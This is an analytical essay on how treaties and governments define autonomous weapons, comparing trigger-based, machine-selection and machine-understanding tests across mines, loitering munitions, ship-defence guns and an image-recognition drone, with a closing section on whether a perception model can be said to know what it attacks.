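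Governments agreed more in practice than in their legal arguments. Britain told the same meeting in 2003 that it considered tilt rods, tripwires and break wires unacceptable ways to detonate anti-tank mines. A German paper concluded that no one could design a tilt rod that a person would not set off. Hungary withdrew 400,000 mines with tilt-rod fuzes from service, and in 2004 Slovakia was destroying 8,954, keeping 100 for demining training and research.

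Anti-handling devices complicate the test further. These explode when someone tries to move or disarm a mine, and the Ottawa Convention provides that an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine merely by having one. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* recounts how negotiators defined them in September 1997. The draft covered devices that activate when someone tries to tamper with the mine. Britain proposed adding "or otherwise disturb", and Norway wanted "or otherwise intentionally disturb", so that the ban would cover a mine that explodes when someone disturbs it unintentionally. Sweden supported the British wording, but most of the other speakers supported Norway, and Britain accepted the extra word a day later. The account comes from Stephen Goose, who was not a neutral observer because he was deputy head of the campaigners' delegation, but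 the treaty does include the word "intentionally".

Whether the mine satisfies the definition depends on the intention of the person who touches it, which no fuze can measure. A tilt switch registers the same movement whether an enemy engineer lifts the mine or a farmer's plough knocks it. Manufacturers can make the switch less sensitive, which may spare some farmers, but the switch still cannot detect intention.

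It is also unclear whose design counts, since a mine may be modified after it leaves the factory. According to Landmine Monitor, troops can fit almost any anti-vehicle mine with an anti-handling device in the field, using common firing devices. Canada's implementing law covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person, so it applies to a soldier who modifies a mine as well as to its maker. A design-purpose test for autonomous weapons would need a similar addition, because users can retrain a drone's model or load a new target list. The GGE rejected the wording "designed to" in 2026.

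### Sensors and target profiles

The ICRC defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, regardless of the maker's purpose. Its position paper explains "without human intervention" in terms of a trigger, although the definition sounds like the machine-selection test. After a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors sets off the use of force on the basis of a generalised target profile. The sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, sound, electromagnetic signals or weight. Because weight is on the list, a pressure plate counts as a sensor and "at least 150 kilograms" as a target profile.

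The paper therefore calls mines that their victims detonate "rudimentary autonomous weapons", and says its definition also covers sensor-fuzed munitions, some loitering munitions and close-in guns such as the Phalanx. The definition excludes mines that a soldier detonates by wire or radio, software that only advises a human decision-maker, and weapons that only navigate by themselves. The technology can be very simple, because the ICRC's concern is that the user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit.

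In *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy*, Hayir criticises the ICRC's approach as vague. The ICRC has defined autonomous weapons by autonomy in their "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, and Hayir wants a framework, based on IHL, for deciding which functions are critical. The explanation in terms of sensors and profiles meets part of this criticism, because engineers can establish whether a sensor reading triggers the use of force. It also makes the word "select" almost redundant. A reader who thinks that a mine selects nothing will suspect that the ICRC has included mines by giving "select" an unusual meaning, and that suspicion is partly right.

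The British non-profit Article 36 offers a definition that doesn't use the word "autonomy". Its paper *Target profiles* (2019) contrasts two ways of applying force. With an ordinary shell or bomb, a commander chooses a place and time at which the target should be present, and the weapon needs no description of the target. With a mine or a missile-defence system, nobody sets the exact place and time. The weapon carries a description of a type of target, based on features its sensor can detect, and applies force wherever and whenever something matches.

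This contrast corrects a weakness in the bare trigger test. That test could also cover an artillery shell with a contact fuze, since the shell explodes when it touches something. Hardly anyone would call the shell autonomous, because the gunner has already decided where and when it will strike. The trigger test therefore has to require that the surroundings determine the place and time of the attack, within any limits the user has set.

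Article 36 describes the common process as "sensor-analysis-force". In an anti-personnel mine with a spring that gives way at 10 kilograms, the plate is the sensor, the compression of the spring is the analysis and the explosion is the force. Article 36 does not separate "automatic" from "autonomous" weapons at this stage, because both kinds go through the same three steps. It argues that those who want to distinguish them by predictability should first define the larger class that includes both.

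The target profile is the set P from the mine dispute. For the 10-kilogram mine, P includes soldiers, civilians, many animals and every vehicle. The profile of a mine set at 150 kilograms lies inside that set, since anything that presses with more than 150 kilograms also presses with more than 10. For a naval weapon programmed with the sound of one particular enemy ship, P and T might almost coincide. If makers narrow P to spare unintended objects, some real targets may no longer match, which gives armies a reason to keep profiles broad.

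How much a broad profile matters depends on where people use the weapon. Suppose a weapon attacks the first engine heat it detects, and each of the m military and c civilian vehicles in the area is equally likely to be detected first. The chance that it attacks a military vehicle is then m / (m + c). With three armoured vehicles and no civilian traffic, that chance is 100 per cent. Adding 27 civilian cars reduces it to 10 per cent. Article 36 concludes that commanders must understand everything that falls within the profile, including what they do not want to hit. They don't need to know the sensor values themselves, so long as testers have found out what matches the profile and told them.

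Some proposals would add a second profile of things to spare, so that a weapon would attack a vehicle unless it detected, for example, a red cross. Article 36 objects that IHL presumes people and objects to be civilian in case of doubt. A weapon that spares only what it recognises as protected would instead require civilians to make themselves recognisable to it. The objection is sound if armies use the second profile as a substitute for checking the area. Used in addition to those checks, the profile could still prevent some deaths.

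### The proposed ban on weapons that people set off

A further objection applies to weapons that use profiles of people, even if every person they hit is an enemy soldier. *Target profiles* argues that such a weapon kills people "simply as producers or possessors of certain sensor-identifiable characteristics". This treats soldiers as well as civilians as objects. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) calls for such weapons to be prohibited, partly for this reason, but insists that this prohibition alone would not be enough. The objection concerns how a weapon finds its target, so it does not apply to a drone that uses a profile of vehicles to recognise tanks, even if the drone kills the crew inside.

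The ICRC's August 2026 proposal would write this idea into law using words from the mine treaties. It would prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used" so that a person sets them off by being present, coming near or touching them. The ICRC says it can hardly envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because the law also protects wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also warns that such weapons, if developed, might be used in law enforcement or misused by armed groups or criminals.

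The added words "or used" deal with the soldier who fits a tilt rod to a lawful mine. A second clause covers weapons whose target profile "otherwise represents" people, presumably including one that homes in on a particular person's phone signal. The wording does not resolve the old dispute about what "designed" means. Makers might build a submunition to attack hot engines, and gunners might fire it at a column of tanks, but it might also respond to people crowded round a fire. If "designed" refers to the purpose of the makers and gunners, the ban does not apply, because neither wanted the weapon to attack people. If it means what the ICRC said it meant in 2003, the ban applies when people can easily trigger the weapon. Testers can measure how often people trigger it, but the proposal sets no limit, so someone would have to decide what rate counts as "easily".

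The November Review Conference did not adopt any ban. JURIST reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots criticised the GGE's new two-year mandate for delaying prohibitions on autonomous anti-personnel systems.

### Does the test cover too much?

Critics of the trigger test object that it covers land mines and ship-defense guns that have been in use for decades, while most people worried about autonomous weapons have something newer in mind. Article 36 (2019) responds by proposing a treaty that would start with all weapons that apply force on the basis of sensor data, without a person evaluating the data or setting the time and place. The treaty would prohibit weapons that use sensors to identify people as targets and those too complex for a commander to control. The rest would stay lawful, subject to duties to understand the weapon and to limit the area and duration of its use.

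The Phalanx would mostly comply with rules of this kind. The ICRC's position paper notes that armies and navies already use most such systems against missiles and other military objects, usually away from civilians, and that an operator can almost always intervene. The restrictions it proposes would require much the same. A ship on the open sea could probably meet them without changing anything, but in a busy harbour the condition that no civilians be present might force the crew to switch off the automatic mode. A navy may object to that, but its objection would be to one restriction rather than to the definition.

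The tank-hunting drone would have more difficulty meeting a requirement that users understand its target profile. Article 36 considers a system too complex if its profile was built by machine learning and commanders do not know which characteristics will actually cause an attack, as is the case with most vision models. A pressure mine would meet the requirement because any soldier can describe its profile, even though it cannot distinguish a tank from a lorry. The requirement therefore favours crude weapons unless the treaty also restricts where they may be used and against what.

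Drafters can leave mines to the existing treaties. The GGE chair's draft of July 2024 excluded mines by name from its description of autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) responds that mines fit the description, but acknowledges that other rules and discussions already deal with them. The ICRC likewise wants any new limits to supplement the weapons treaties rather than replace them. Excluding mines because other rules cover them avoids duplicating the law and leaves open whether a mine is autonomous.

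This solution has a gap at sea, because a new treaty that excluded "mines" without qualification would not cover a weapon like CAPTOR. Navies call CAPTOR a mine, although it classifies submarines by their sound and sends a torpedo after them. The 1907 convention would be a poor substitute, because its rules on mines concern contact mines, and CAPTOR is not one. A drafter could close the gap by excluding only the mines that another treaty regulates, or only those that explode where they lie.

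The other difficulty is that treaties bind only their parties. The Ottawa Convention had 166 before the recent withdrawals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be bound on December 27, 2025, as MAG, a mine-clearance charity, noted that day. Finland followed on January 10, 2026, according to the convention's *Finland* page, and Poland on February 20, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). These five withdrawals leave 161 parties, not counting any state that has joined since. Ukraine, still a party, says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

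The five states left the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia. If an instrument on autonomous weapons covered mines and adopted the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons triggered by their victims, any of the five that joined would have to give up anti-personnel mines again. Finland or Poland would therefore probably insist on excluding mines, whatever they think about drones. Their anti-personnel mines would then remain subject to the CCW's 1996 protocol, which restricts how armies lay them but does not ban them.

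### How the test sorts the eight weapons

| Weapon | What sets off the attack | Autonomous under the trigger test? | Treaty rules written for this trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | A vehicle's weight | Yes | CCW Protocol II and its 1996 amendment |
| Influence mine at sea | A ship's magnetism, sound or pressure | Yes | None; the 1907 convention covers contact mines |
| CAPTOR | A submarine's sound | Yes | None |
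| Sensor-fuzed submunition | A vehicle's heat and shape | Yes | Cluster munitions convention, which can exempt it |
| Harpy | A radar's transmissions | Yes | None |
| Phalanx | An object's speed and course | Yes, in automatic mode | None |
| Drone with a lock | An operator's choice of a marked vehicle | No | None |
| Drone with a learned model | An image score above the threshold | Yes | None |

The submunition is the least certain entry. The gunners choose the area and almost the exact moment of the strike. If they fire at a single tank whose position they know, the sensor does little more than correct their aim. The ICRC and Article 36 still include it, which is reasonable because when several vehicles are below, the sensor determines which one the warhead hits.

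The two drones can be physically identical. An operator marks a vehicle for one, and the other attacks anything its model scores highly enough as a target, so a software update alone could move a drone from one class to the other. Improving the model would not change the drone's class. Under the trigger test, a drone that mistakes half the lorries it sees for tanks is as autonomous as one that never makes a mistake, so a government could not exempt a weapon from the treaty by calling its software too simple or too reliable to count.

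## Definitions that require the machine to select or understand

Under the machine-selection test, a weapon is autonomous only if its software picks the target from among possible ones, so a drafter may be able to exclude pressure mines without naming them. The machine-understanding test also requires the weapon to understand its situation or what its commander wants. Governments have tried both tests, and neither classifies weapons quite as its supporters want.

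### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage ...". A weapon that an operator supervises and can override still counts, because it can attack without further input. The directive is internal policy, so its definition determines which projects need special approval, not which weapons are legal. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it.

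The Department of Defense reissued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new definition dropped the word "human" before "operator". This changes less than it seems to, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person. The 2023 version appears to still be in force. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan called for an update to the department's definitions and complained that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

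Neither version of the directive applies to mines, so they don't need approval under it. The 2012 version includes them in a list of exclusions, and the 2023 version gives them their own line, which reads only "Mines". This doesn't necessarily mean that mines would otherwise meet the definition, because the exclusions also cover unguided munitions, which plainly select nothing. The exclusions may only mark the limits of the policy, so they don't settle whether a mine selects its target.

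The glossary does not define "mine" either. The directive presumably does not cover CAPTOR, because the US Navy calls it a mine. If the navy put the same sensors and torpedo in an underwater vehicle, the project would probably need approval.

The American directive leaves mines out altogether, whereas the Phalanx meets its definition but qualifies for an exemption. The directive exempts from the senior review supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The 2012 exemption excluded weapons that select humans as targets, and the 2023 version covers only weapons that attack equipment. Exempting a weapon is more informative than leaving it out, because the drafters must state which features make it acceptable.

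### Crootof's "conclusions"

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Rebecca Crootof (2015) set out to clarify the American definition, which she considered the best available but ambiguous. She defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "based on conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints", it "is capable of independently selecting and engaging targets".

A "weapon system" includes the equipment and software that the weapon needs, and it does not have to be lethal. It can consist of code alone. Crootof's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that was apparently meant to damage Iranian centrifuges.

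The phrase "is capable of" means that a weapon is classified by its abilities, whatever mode its users choose. Crootof found that readers of the American definition often treated supervised weapons as a separate class, although the word "can" already covered them. She compares these weapons to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that can either clean a dirty patch its owner shows it or find its own way round the room. The Roomba is autonomous even if its owner only ever uses the first mode. Aegis, the American combat system through which a ship can operate its Phalanx, likewise has a mode for when the crew is incapacitated, and the weapon is autonomous even if no crew ever uses that mode.

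"Independently" means that no person has to take an affirmative step towards attacking the specific target. A weapon can still be autonomous if a person has the power to veto the attack or gives it a hurried approval. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, recommends a response, and an operator has seconds to authorise it. Crootof argues that the operator needs enough time to assess the target, its military significance and the likely incidental harm. Without that time the approval is a formality, so she classes Iron Dome as autonomous. Her test is a sensible way to describe who is really deciding, but it fits badly with the words "is capable of". The same battery could be autonomous against a rocket ten seconds away and not against one that leaves the operator several minutes.

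Crootof includes the phrase about "conclusions" to separate ordinary mines from autonomous weapons. An ordinary landmine gathers information, such as a tug on a wire or pressure on a plate, but she classes it as "automated" because it merely reacts. A mine with autonomous capabilities would process the data further, perhaps to determine whether a child or a tank had triggered the sensor, and explode or not depending on the result. She concedes that critics could call this line arbitrary "with some justification", since a mine that explodes when triggered looks like a simpler version of one that evaluates the weight first. But she maintains that even a minimal level of independent analysis is a relevant difference.

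The concession is more damaging than she allows. The fuze of a TM-62M already evaluates weight, in the sense that it fires under a lorry but not under a person on foot. Suppose an engineer replaces it with an electronic scale and one line of code that compares the reading with 150 kilograms. If only the second mine derives a conclusion, two weapons that attack the same vehicles fall into different classes because their fuzes are built differently. Crootof herself warns against definitions that use technical differences to separate weapons that operate similarly in practice. If neither mine derives a conclusion, someone has to decide how much more code would be enough. This problem already arises with the naval mines discussed earlier. A coil and relay that respond to a ship's magnetism seem to be a trigger, whereas the Quickstrike's separate algorithms for patrol boats, submarines and large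 ships look like analysis. Mines that combine two sensors fall somewhere in between.

Crootof excludes landmines, objecting that broader definitions, such as one by the philosopher Peter Asaro, put the crudest landmine in the same class as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This would be a serious fault if everything in a class had to follow the same rules, but it does little harm in a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts others.

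Her definition still covers the Phalanx, the Harpy and encapsulated torpedo mines, so she concludes that autonomous weapons were already in service in 2015, when most lawyers on both sides of the debate thought they were yet to come. She therefore argues that such weapons cannot be unlawful as a class, because armed forces were already using some of them lawfully, and that states would be unlikely to give them all up.

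Crootof could not classify Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that compares radar echoes with a signature in its memory and rejects those that do not match. She did not know whether operators load the signature of one particular target or a set of general characteristics, and she would call the missile autonomous only in the latter case. This is an odd result for a definition based on what the machine does, because the missile would run the same comparison either way.

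### Matching a profile or choosing among matches

The word "select" causes much of this difficulty, and the US Department of Defense has changed how it defines the term. Its 2012 glossary defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which sounds like a decision. The 2023 version calls it the "identification" of a target for engagement, which sounds more like recognition. If software draws a box around a tank on an operator's screen and waits, it has selected nothing under the 2012 wording, but one could argue that it has under the 2023 wording. However, the 2023 glossary separately allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets for an operator to choose from.

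*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) reports a related criticism from Roff, who objected in 2014 that "select" might or might not include detecting the target. If it does not, readers may assume that a person detects the target and overlook the ethical and technical problems of machine detection. The ICRC's 2016 definition addressed this by explaining "select" as "search for or detect, identify, track, select", which is broad enough to include detection but circular, because it uses "select" to define "select".

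A weapon that only matches will attack any object it comes across whose score f(x) exceeds the threshold t. A weapon that chooses compares all the objects within its reach that exceed the threshold and attacks, for example, the one with the highest score. Crootof contrasts autonomous weapons with merely triggered ones using the phrase "select among", borrowed from the legal scholars Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, and the phrase suggests choosing.

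People who favour the machine-selection test usually want it to exclude the pressure mine and include the Harpy, but neither meaning of "select" does both. If selecting means matching a target to a profile, the test includes the mine, whose crude profile fits a lorry that drives over it but not a cyclist. The test excludes the mine if selecting means choosing between targets, but then it also excludes the Harpy, BONUS and CAPTOR, because none of them is known to rank its targets.

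The choosing version has two further problems. When M contains a single object, such as the only radar in an area, matching and choosing lead to the same attack, so an inspector would have to read the code to tell which the weapon had done. A treaty that covered only weapons that choose could also encourage manufacturers to build worse ones. Suppose a drone has a threshold of 0.6, and its model gives a tractor a score of 0.62 and a tank 0.97. A drone that compares the two scores will attack the tank, but one that dives on the first match will hit the tractor if it sees the tractor first. The treaty would cover only the drone that compares, and its manufacturer could avoid the treaty by deleting the comparison.

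"Search" fits the usual intuitions better. In 2017 Norway described fully autonomous weapons as ones that would "search for, identify and attack targets", according to Taddeo and Blanchard. This covers the Harpy but not a pressure mine. CAPTOR is stationary but listens for submarines over a wide area. However, these weapons differ mainly in how much ground or water their sensors and movement let them cover. Engineers can measure that coverage, whereas no one can measure selection, but it has little to do with how the machine arrives at a target.

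Critics therefore object that "select" has no agreed threshold. The British Ministry of Defence likewise wrote in 2018 that no clear and universally agreed boundary separated autonomy from automation, and the ICRC said something similar in 2019. Laws often draw lines across a continuum that has no natural boundary, as Zambia's mine law does at 150 kilograms. But that law uses a measurable quantity. A drafter who wanted a line for selection would first have to decide what to measure, and the candidates above classify the same weapons differently.

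### Weapons that understand their orders

British military doctrine of 2011 set a much higher threshold for autonomy. It defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and of then choosing a course of action without depending on human oversight. According to the accompanying explanation, which Crootof quotes, such systems would in effect be "self-aware" and have to match a human's understanding of a situation. A system that demonstrably followed rules without that understanding was only "automated", however complex the rules. In 2016 Britain told the other CCW states that a fully autonomous weapon would understand what its commander intended and, perhaps more importantly, why.

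Suppose a commander sends the tank-hunting drone described earlier to keep an armoured column from crossing a bridge, and the bridge collapses while the drone is on its way. A drone that understood the purpose of its mission would realise that destroying the tanks might no longer be necessary, even if no programmer had anticipated the collapse. The tank-hunting drone would still find a tank and dive on it.

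A House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that the British definition was out of step with those of Britain's partners, which focus on whether a human intervenes. The government replied in 2019 that states had not yet agreed on a definition. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, Britain later adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system but kept its own 2016 and 2018 versions. NATO's definition refers to a system that decides and acts towards goals using acquired knowledge and "an evolving situational awareness". This is less demanding than understanding a commander's reasons, so by 2022 Britain formally had two standards.

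Germany also referred to self-awareness in an earlier account of autonomy, but its 2020 definition omits it and describes weapons that "completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment". What the definition covers depends on the meaning of "employment". If the word means launching the weapon, the definition does not cover the tank-hunting drone, because an officer decides to launch it, and it is hard to think of any weapon the definition would cover. If it means each individual attack, the definition covers the drone and perhaps the mine as well.

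China's 2018 proposal did not require understanding, but it set the bar about as high by listing five features:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. It evolves, by learning from its environment and expanding its abilities beyond what people expect.

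The pressure mine comes closer to this description than the drone. It is lethal, works alone, has no remote off switch and explodes under anything heavy enough, so it arguably lacks only the fifth feature. The drone is designed to distinguish tanks from other objects, and its model stays fixed in flight. The fourth feature also makes the list almost useless as the basis for a ban, because a weapon that nobody can direct at a military objective is already unlawful. Taddeo and Blanchard contrast the list with a 2011 definition by the Chinese armed forces, which easily covers the drone because it includes weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

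Germany had replaced its reference to self-awareness by 2020. It is less certain whether Britain and China still hold their definitions. Both take part in the GGE, which works by consensus, and neither blocked the characterization of September 2026, which concerns finding and engaging a target, not understanding or learning. A government can accept a text in negotiations and keep another definition in its own doctrine, but neither Britain nor China still seems to insist in Geneva that an autonomous weapon must be able to understand or learn.

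### What a high bar keeps out

A ban based on the machine-understanding test would not affect any weapon that an army actually has, which is the obvious objection to the test. None of the eight weapons understands its commander's intent in the British sense. France's 2016 description, which required a total absence of human supervision, had a similar consequence, and France openly stated that such weapons did not yet exist. Article 36, a campaign group, warned in 2018 that Britain's promise not to develop autonomous weapons could "appear progressive" while leaving it free to build weapons with more and more autonomy. Crootof had reached much the same conclusion about the 2011 definition.

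Supporters can reply that this is what a definition ought to do. Navies have used ship-defence guns for decades without much protest, and a treaty that did not cover them would be easier to agree. A high bar would also direct attention to what would be new about a future weapon, its ability to work out for itself what to do. Banning a weapon before it exists would not be absurd either. Even Russia, which opposed a preventive ban on autonomous weapons in 2017, acknowledged that states had agreed such bans on other weapons.

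The first half of this reply does not show that a definition must require understanding, because drafters can protect ship-defence guns more directly. The American directive exempts them from its senior review, and Norway's 2017 description left out highly automatic weapons already in use that operate within tight limits of space and time. Both approaches keep the tank-hunting drone within the definition without requiring the machine to understand anything.

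A weapon that understood what its commander wanted and why could call off the attack at the collapsed bridge, and might also do so if the tank turned out to be a museum piece. Such a weapon would carry risks too, since it might reach conclusions its commander did not share. But if the definition requires understanding, a ban would leave armies free to use weapons that do not understand, including a drone that cannot tell when its orders no longer make sense. It is difficult to see why the law should always be stricter about weapons that understand.

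Understanding would also be hard to recognise if a machine had it. Taddeo and Blanchard wrote in 2022 that AI systems did not have the abilities in the British definition and were very unlikely to gain them. If understanding means acting sensibly on a general instruction, that forecast has held up poorly, because software agents now carry out long tasks from a few sentences of ordinary language. A government could still insist that such an agent, installed in a weapon, only follows instructions. All software executes instructions at some level, so a ministry that took the 2011 explanation strictly might never have to call any weapon autonomous.

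### Twelve official definitions compared

Taddeo and Blanchard tried to get past these disputes by comparing twelve definitions that governments and organisations had written between 2012 and 2020. Nine came from individual European and North American states, Israel and China, and the others from NATO, the ICRC and the US Department of Defense. They looked for recurring features and settled on four: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human intervention and control, and the purpose for which people use the weapon. The British Ministry of Defence funded the research, but the two researchers criticised the British definition at length.

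Taddeo and Blanchard found that several definitions confuse autonomy with a lack of control. France's definition required that a weapon have no link to the chain of command. They object that a machine can be capable of doing a task unaided even while a person supervises it and can stop it. Their argument supports Crootof's wording, "is capable of", and the American treatment of supervised weapons. They also found that only the French and Chinese definitions mentioned learning, that four of the national definitions gave no explicit purpose, and that none specified exactly which steps of an attack the machine takes over.

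These counts are useful but somewhat uncertain. Canada had no official definition, so its entry comes from its defence department. Norway had not settled on a legal definition, and Israel's entry is mostly an argument that weapons never "decide" anything. Whether a definition mentions adaptation is also a matter of interpretation. NATO's "evolving situational awareness" could count, and so could Britain's 2016 remark that an autonomous weapon would not merely follow rules within set parameters. The comparison is strong evidence that officials were describing different things, but weaker evidence of how many governments held each view.

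The definition that Taddeo and Blanchard propose, which they call value-neutral, comes from computer science. A machine has internal states, such as the values in its memory, and a transition rule that takes it from one state to the next. In symbols:

sₙ₊₁ = T(sₙ, xₙ)

Here, s is the state, x is the input and T is the transition rule. On their account, a weapon is autonomous if it can change its own states in pursuit of a goal, in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. People must also deploy it to exert physical force, and it must be able to "identify, select or attack the target" without intervention. It may be able to change T, which amounts to learning in use, but it doesn't have to. A landmine is not autonomous under this definition because it has no goal and simply reacts to a trigger.

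Taddeo and Blanchard's definition is harder to apply to a naval mine with a clock that arms it after a delay, because the mine changes its own state without anyone intervening. They would presumably answer that the mine is not pursuing a goal. But its mechanism is a clock and a relay, and whether these amount to a goal depends on how one describes them. Their paper also contains a more practical criterion, that the machine adjusts its actions in response to feedback. A homing torpedo meets this criterion and a pressure mine does not, but every guided missile meets it too.

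The word "or" widens the definition a good deal, because attacking without intervention is enough to qualify. The drone with a lock counts as autonomous because it steers itself to the vehicle and completes the attack, even though an operator marked the target. Read literally, the definition might even cover an armed drone that only identifies targets and waits for permission to fire. The American definition avoids both results by requiring the weapon to "select *and* engage" targets.

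Taddeo and Blanchard criticise the American and ICRC definitions for omitting the ability to adapt, which they regard as a main source of unpredictability. They are right that a weapon that learns in use may no longer be the weapon that lawyers reviewed. But the tank-hunting drone is hard to predict even though its model stays fixed in flight, and a definition that singled out adaptation would miss that unpredictability.

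### How the tests sort the eight weapons

The table applies four versions of the machine-selection test. It has no column for the machine-understanding test because all eight weapons fail that test, as well as China's list.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | "Select" as choosing among matches | Crootof | Taddeo and Blanchard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Excluded as a mine | No | No | No |
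| Influence mine | Excluded as a mine | No | Depends on its processing | Unclear |
| CAPTOR | Probably excluded as a mine | No | Yes | Probably |
| Sensor-fuzed submunition | Depends on whether the crew chose a particular group of vehicles | No | Probably | Probably |
| Harpy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phalanx | Yes | Only if it ranks threats | Yes | Yes |
| Drone with a lock | No | No, since the operator chose the vehicle | No | Yes, read literally |
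| Drone with a learned model | Yes | Yes, if it ranks vehicles | Yes | Yes |

Crootof's definition comes closest to what most people seem to mean by an autonomous weapon. It excludes the pressure mine and the drone with a lock, and it includes the Harpy and the tank-hunting drone. But it leaves the status of influence mines uncertain, since two weapons in the same minefield could be classified differently because one has a signal processor and the other a relay.

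The learned model makes no difference in any of the columns, since a drone that recognised tanks by hand-written rules and ranked them would get the same answers. The machine-selection test depends on whether the weapon picks a target, not on how well it does so or whether it understands what a tank is.

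## Whether a learned perception model knows what it attacks

Many people would say that the tank-hunting drone still differs from the mine because it recognises tanks, a difference the machine-selection test leaves out. A drafter could therefore call a weapon autonomous only if it knows what it is attacking. That would demand less than the old British definition, since a weapon might know that it was diving on a tank without understanding why its commander wanted the tank destroyed. Philosophers have developed several accounts of knowledge, and each implies a requirement that engineers could at least try to check.

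### Three accounts of knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional account, on which a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. The drone meets the truth condition if the vehicle is a tank, but the belief condition is harder to meet. The closest thing the drone has to a belief is a score above its threshold, which makes it dive. Some philosophers hold that beliefs and desires are just dispositions to behave in suitable ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which examines whether software agents built on language models have such states, notes that even an opponent of this view called it the "standard theory" of desire. On this view, the drone might have a belief, because it is disposed to treat whatever scores highly as a tank.

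Philosophers disagree about whether knowing something requires access to one's justification for it. If it does, an ordinary classifier doesn't know what it identifies, because it produces a score without any grounds for it. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) proposed a remedy called an "epistemic classifier", which finds the training examples that the network represents in nearly the same way as the new image. If those neighbours agree on a label, the classifier gives that label, and otherwise it can decline to answer. A drone with this feature could hold fire on a vehicle unlike anything in its training set, which would be useful whether or not it counts as knowledge. But the check depends on how the network represents images. If the network has learned to sort them by the ground under the vehicle, a tractor on sand may have only tanks on sand as neighbours, and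 the classifier would then label it a tank.

Justified true belief can also fall short of knowledge, as Edmund Gettier famously argued in 1963. Someone who reads 8:14 on a stopped clock at exactly 8:14 has a true belief and a good reason for it, but doesn't know the time. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, finds a similar fault in a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The infected and uninfected images came from different collections, and the model partly learned to tell the collections apart, for example by the space above the patients' shoulders, so its correct answers are partly luck. Vandenburgh asks whether the doctors, rather than the model, know the diagnosis, but the fault lies in the model either way.

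Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot defend it. Goldman later extended the idea to knowledge, which the simplest reliabilist account describes as true belief from a reliable process. That account suits machines and animals well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong compared such a belief to the reading of a good thermometer, and Fred Dretske wanted an account on which even a frog could know things. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) adds that outsiders can verify reliability. For the drone, testers would show the model many vehicles and count its mistakes.

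Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an extract from a book of 1981, instead adds two conditions to true belief. Let p be "this is a tank" and B be the model's flagging it as one:

if p were false, B would not happen

if p were true, B would happen

Both conditions concern situations close to the actual one. Suppose the model flags a tank parked on snow. It meets the first condition only if it would not have flagged a lorry parked there instead, so a model that relied on the snow would fail. It meets the second only if it would still have flagged the tank from a slightly different angle or in poorer light. Nozick says that a belief that meets both conditions "tracks" the truth. Engineers can test for something similar by editing images, first swapping the vehicle while keeping the ground, then swapping the ground while keeping the vehicle.

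Most philosophers now reject Nozick's first condition as a requirement for all knowledge, partly because it implies that people can know they have hands without knowing that no demon is deceiving them about having hands. The condition can still be used to test a tank detector, because this objection is a problem for a theory of knowledge and not for such a test.

### One detector in two places

Suppose the drone's model correctly identifies 95 per cent of the tanks in its view and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. The army uses it first near an assembly area, where one vehicle in five is a tank, and then over a main road, where one in 200 is.

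| | Assembly area | Main road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles seen | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Tanks flagged | 190 of 200 | 95 of 100 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 16 of 800 | 398 of 19,900 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 92% | 19% |
| Share of all outputs that are right | 97.4% | 98.0% |

In general, if s is the share of tanks that the model catches, r the share of other vehicles it wrongly flags and q the share of tanks in the traffic, the share of alarms that are right is

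sq / (sq + r(1 − q))

The model is the same in both columns, so its reliability depends on the setting as well as on the model. If knowledge requires that most of its alarms be right, the model knows a tank when it detects one in the assembly area but not when it detects one on the road.

The last row of the table shows that the answer also depends on which process one measures. If testers count every output, including "not a tank", the model is slightly more reliable on the road, even though four-fifths of its alarms there are wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be more reliable still, at 99.5 per cent. Vandenburgh makes the same point about a disease that affects 2 per cent of patients. Goldman recognised that a process can be described more broadly or more narrowly and that its reliability changes with the description, but he had no precise rule for choosing the description.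 A court would need such a rule to decide whether to judge all the model's outputs, all its alarms, or perhaps only its alarms on that road at night.

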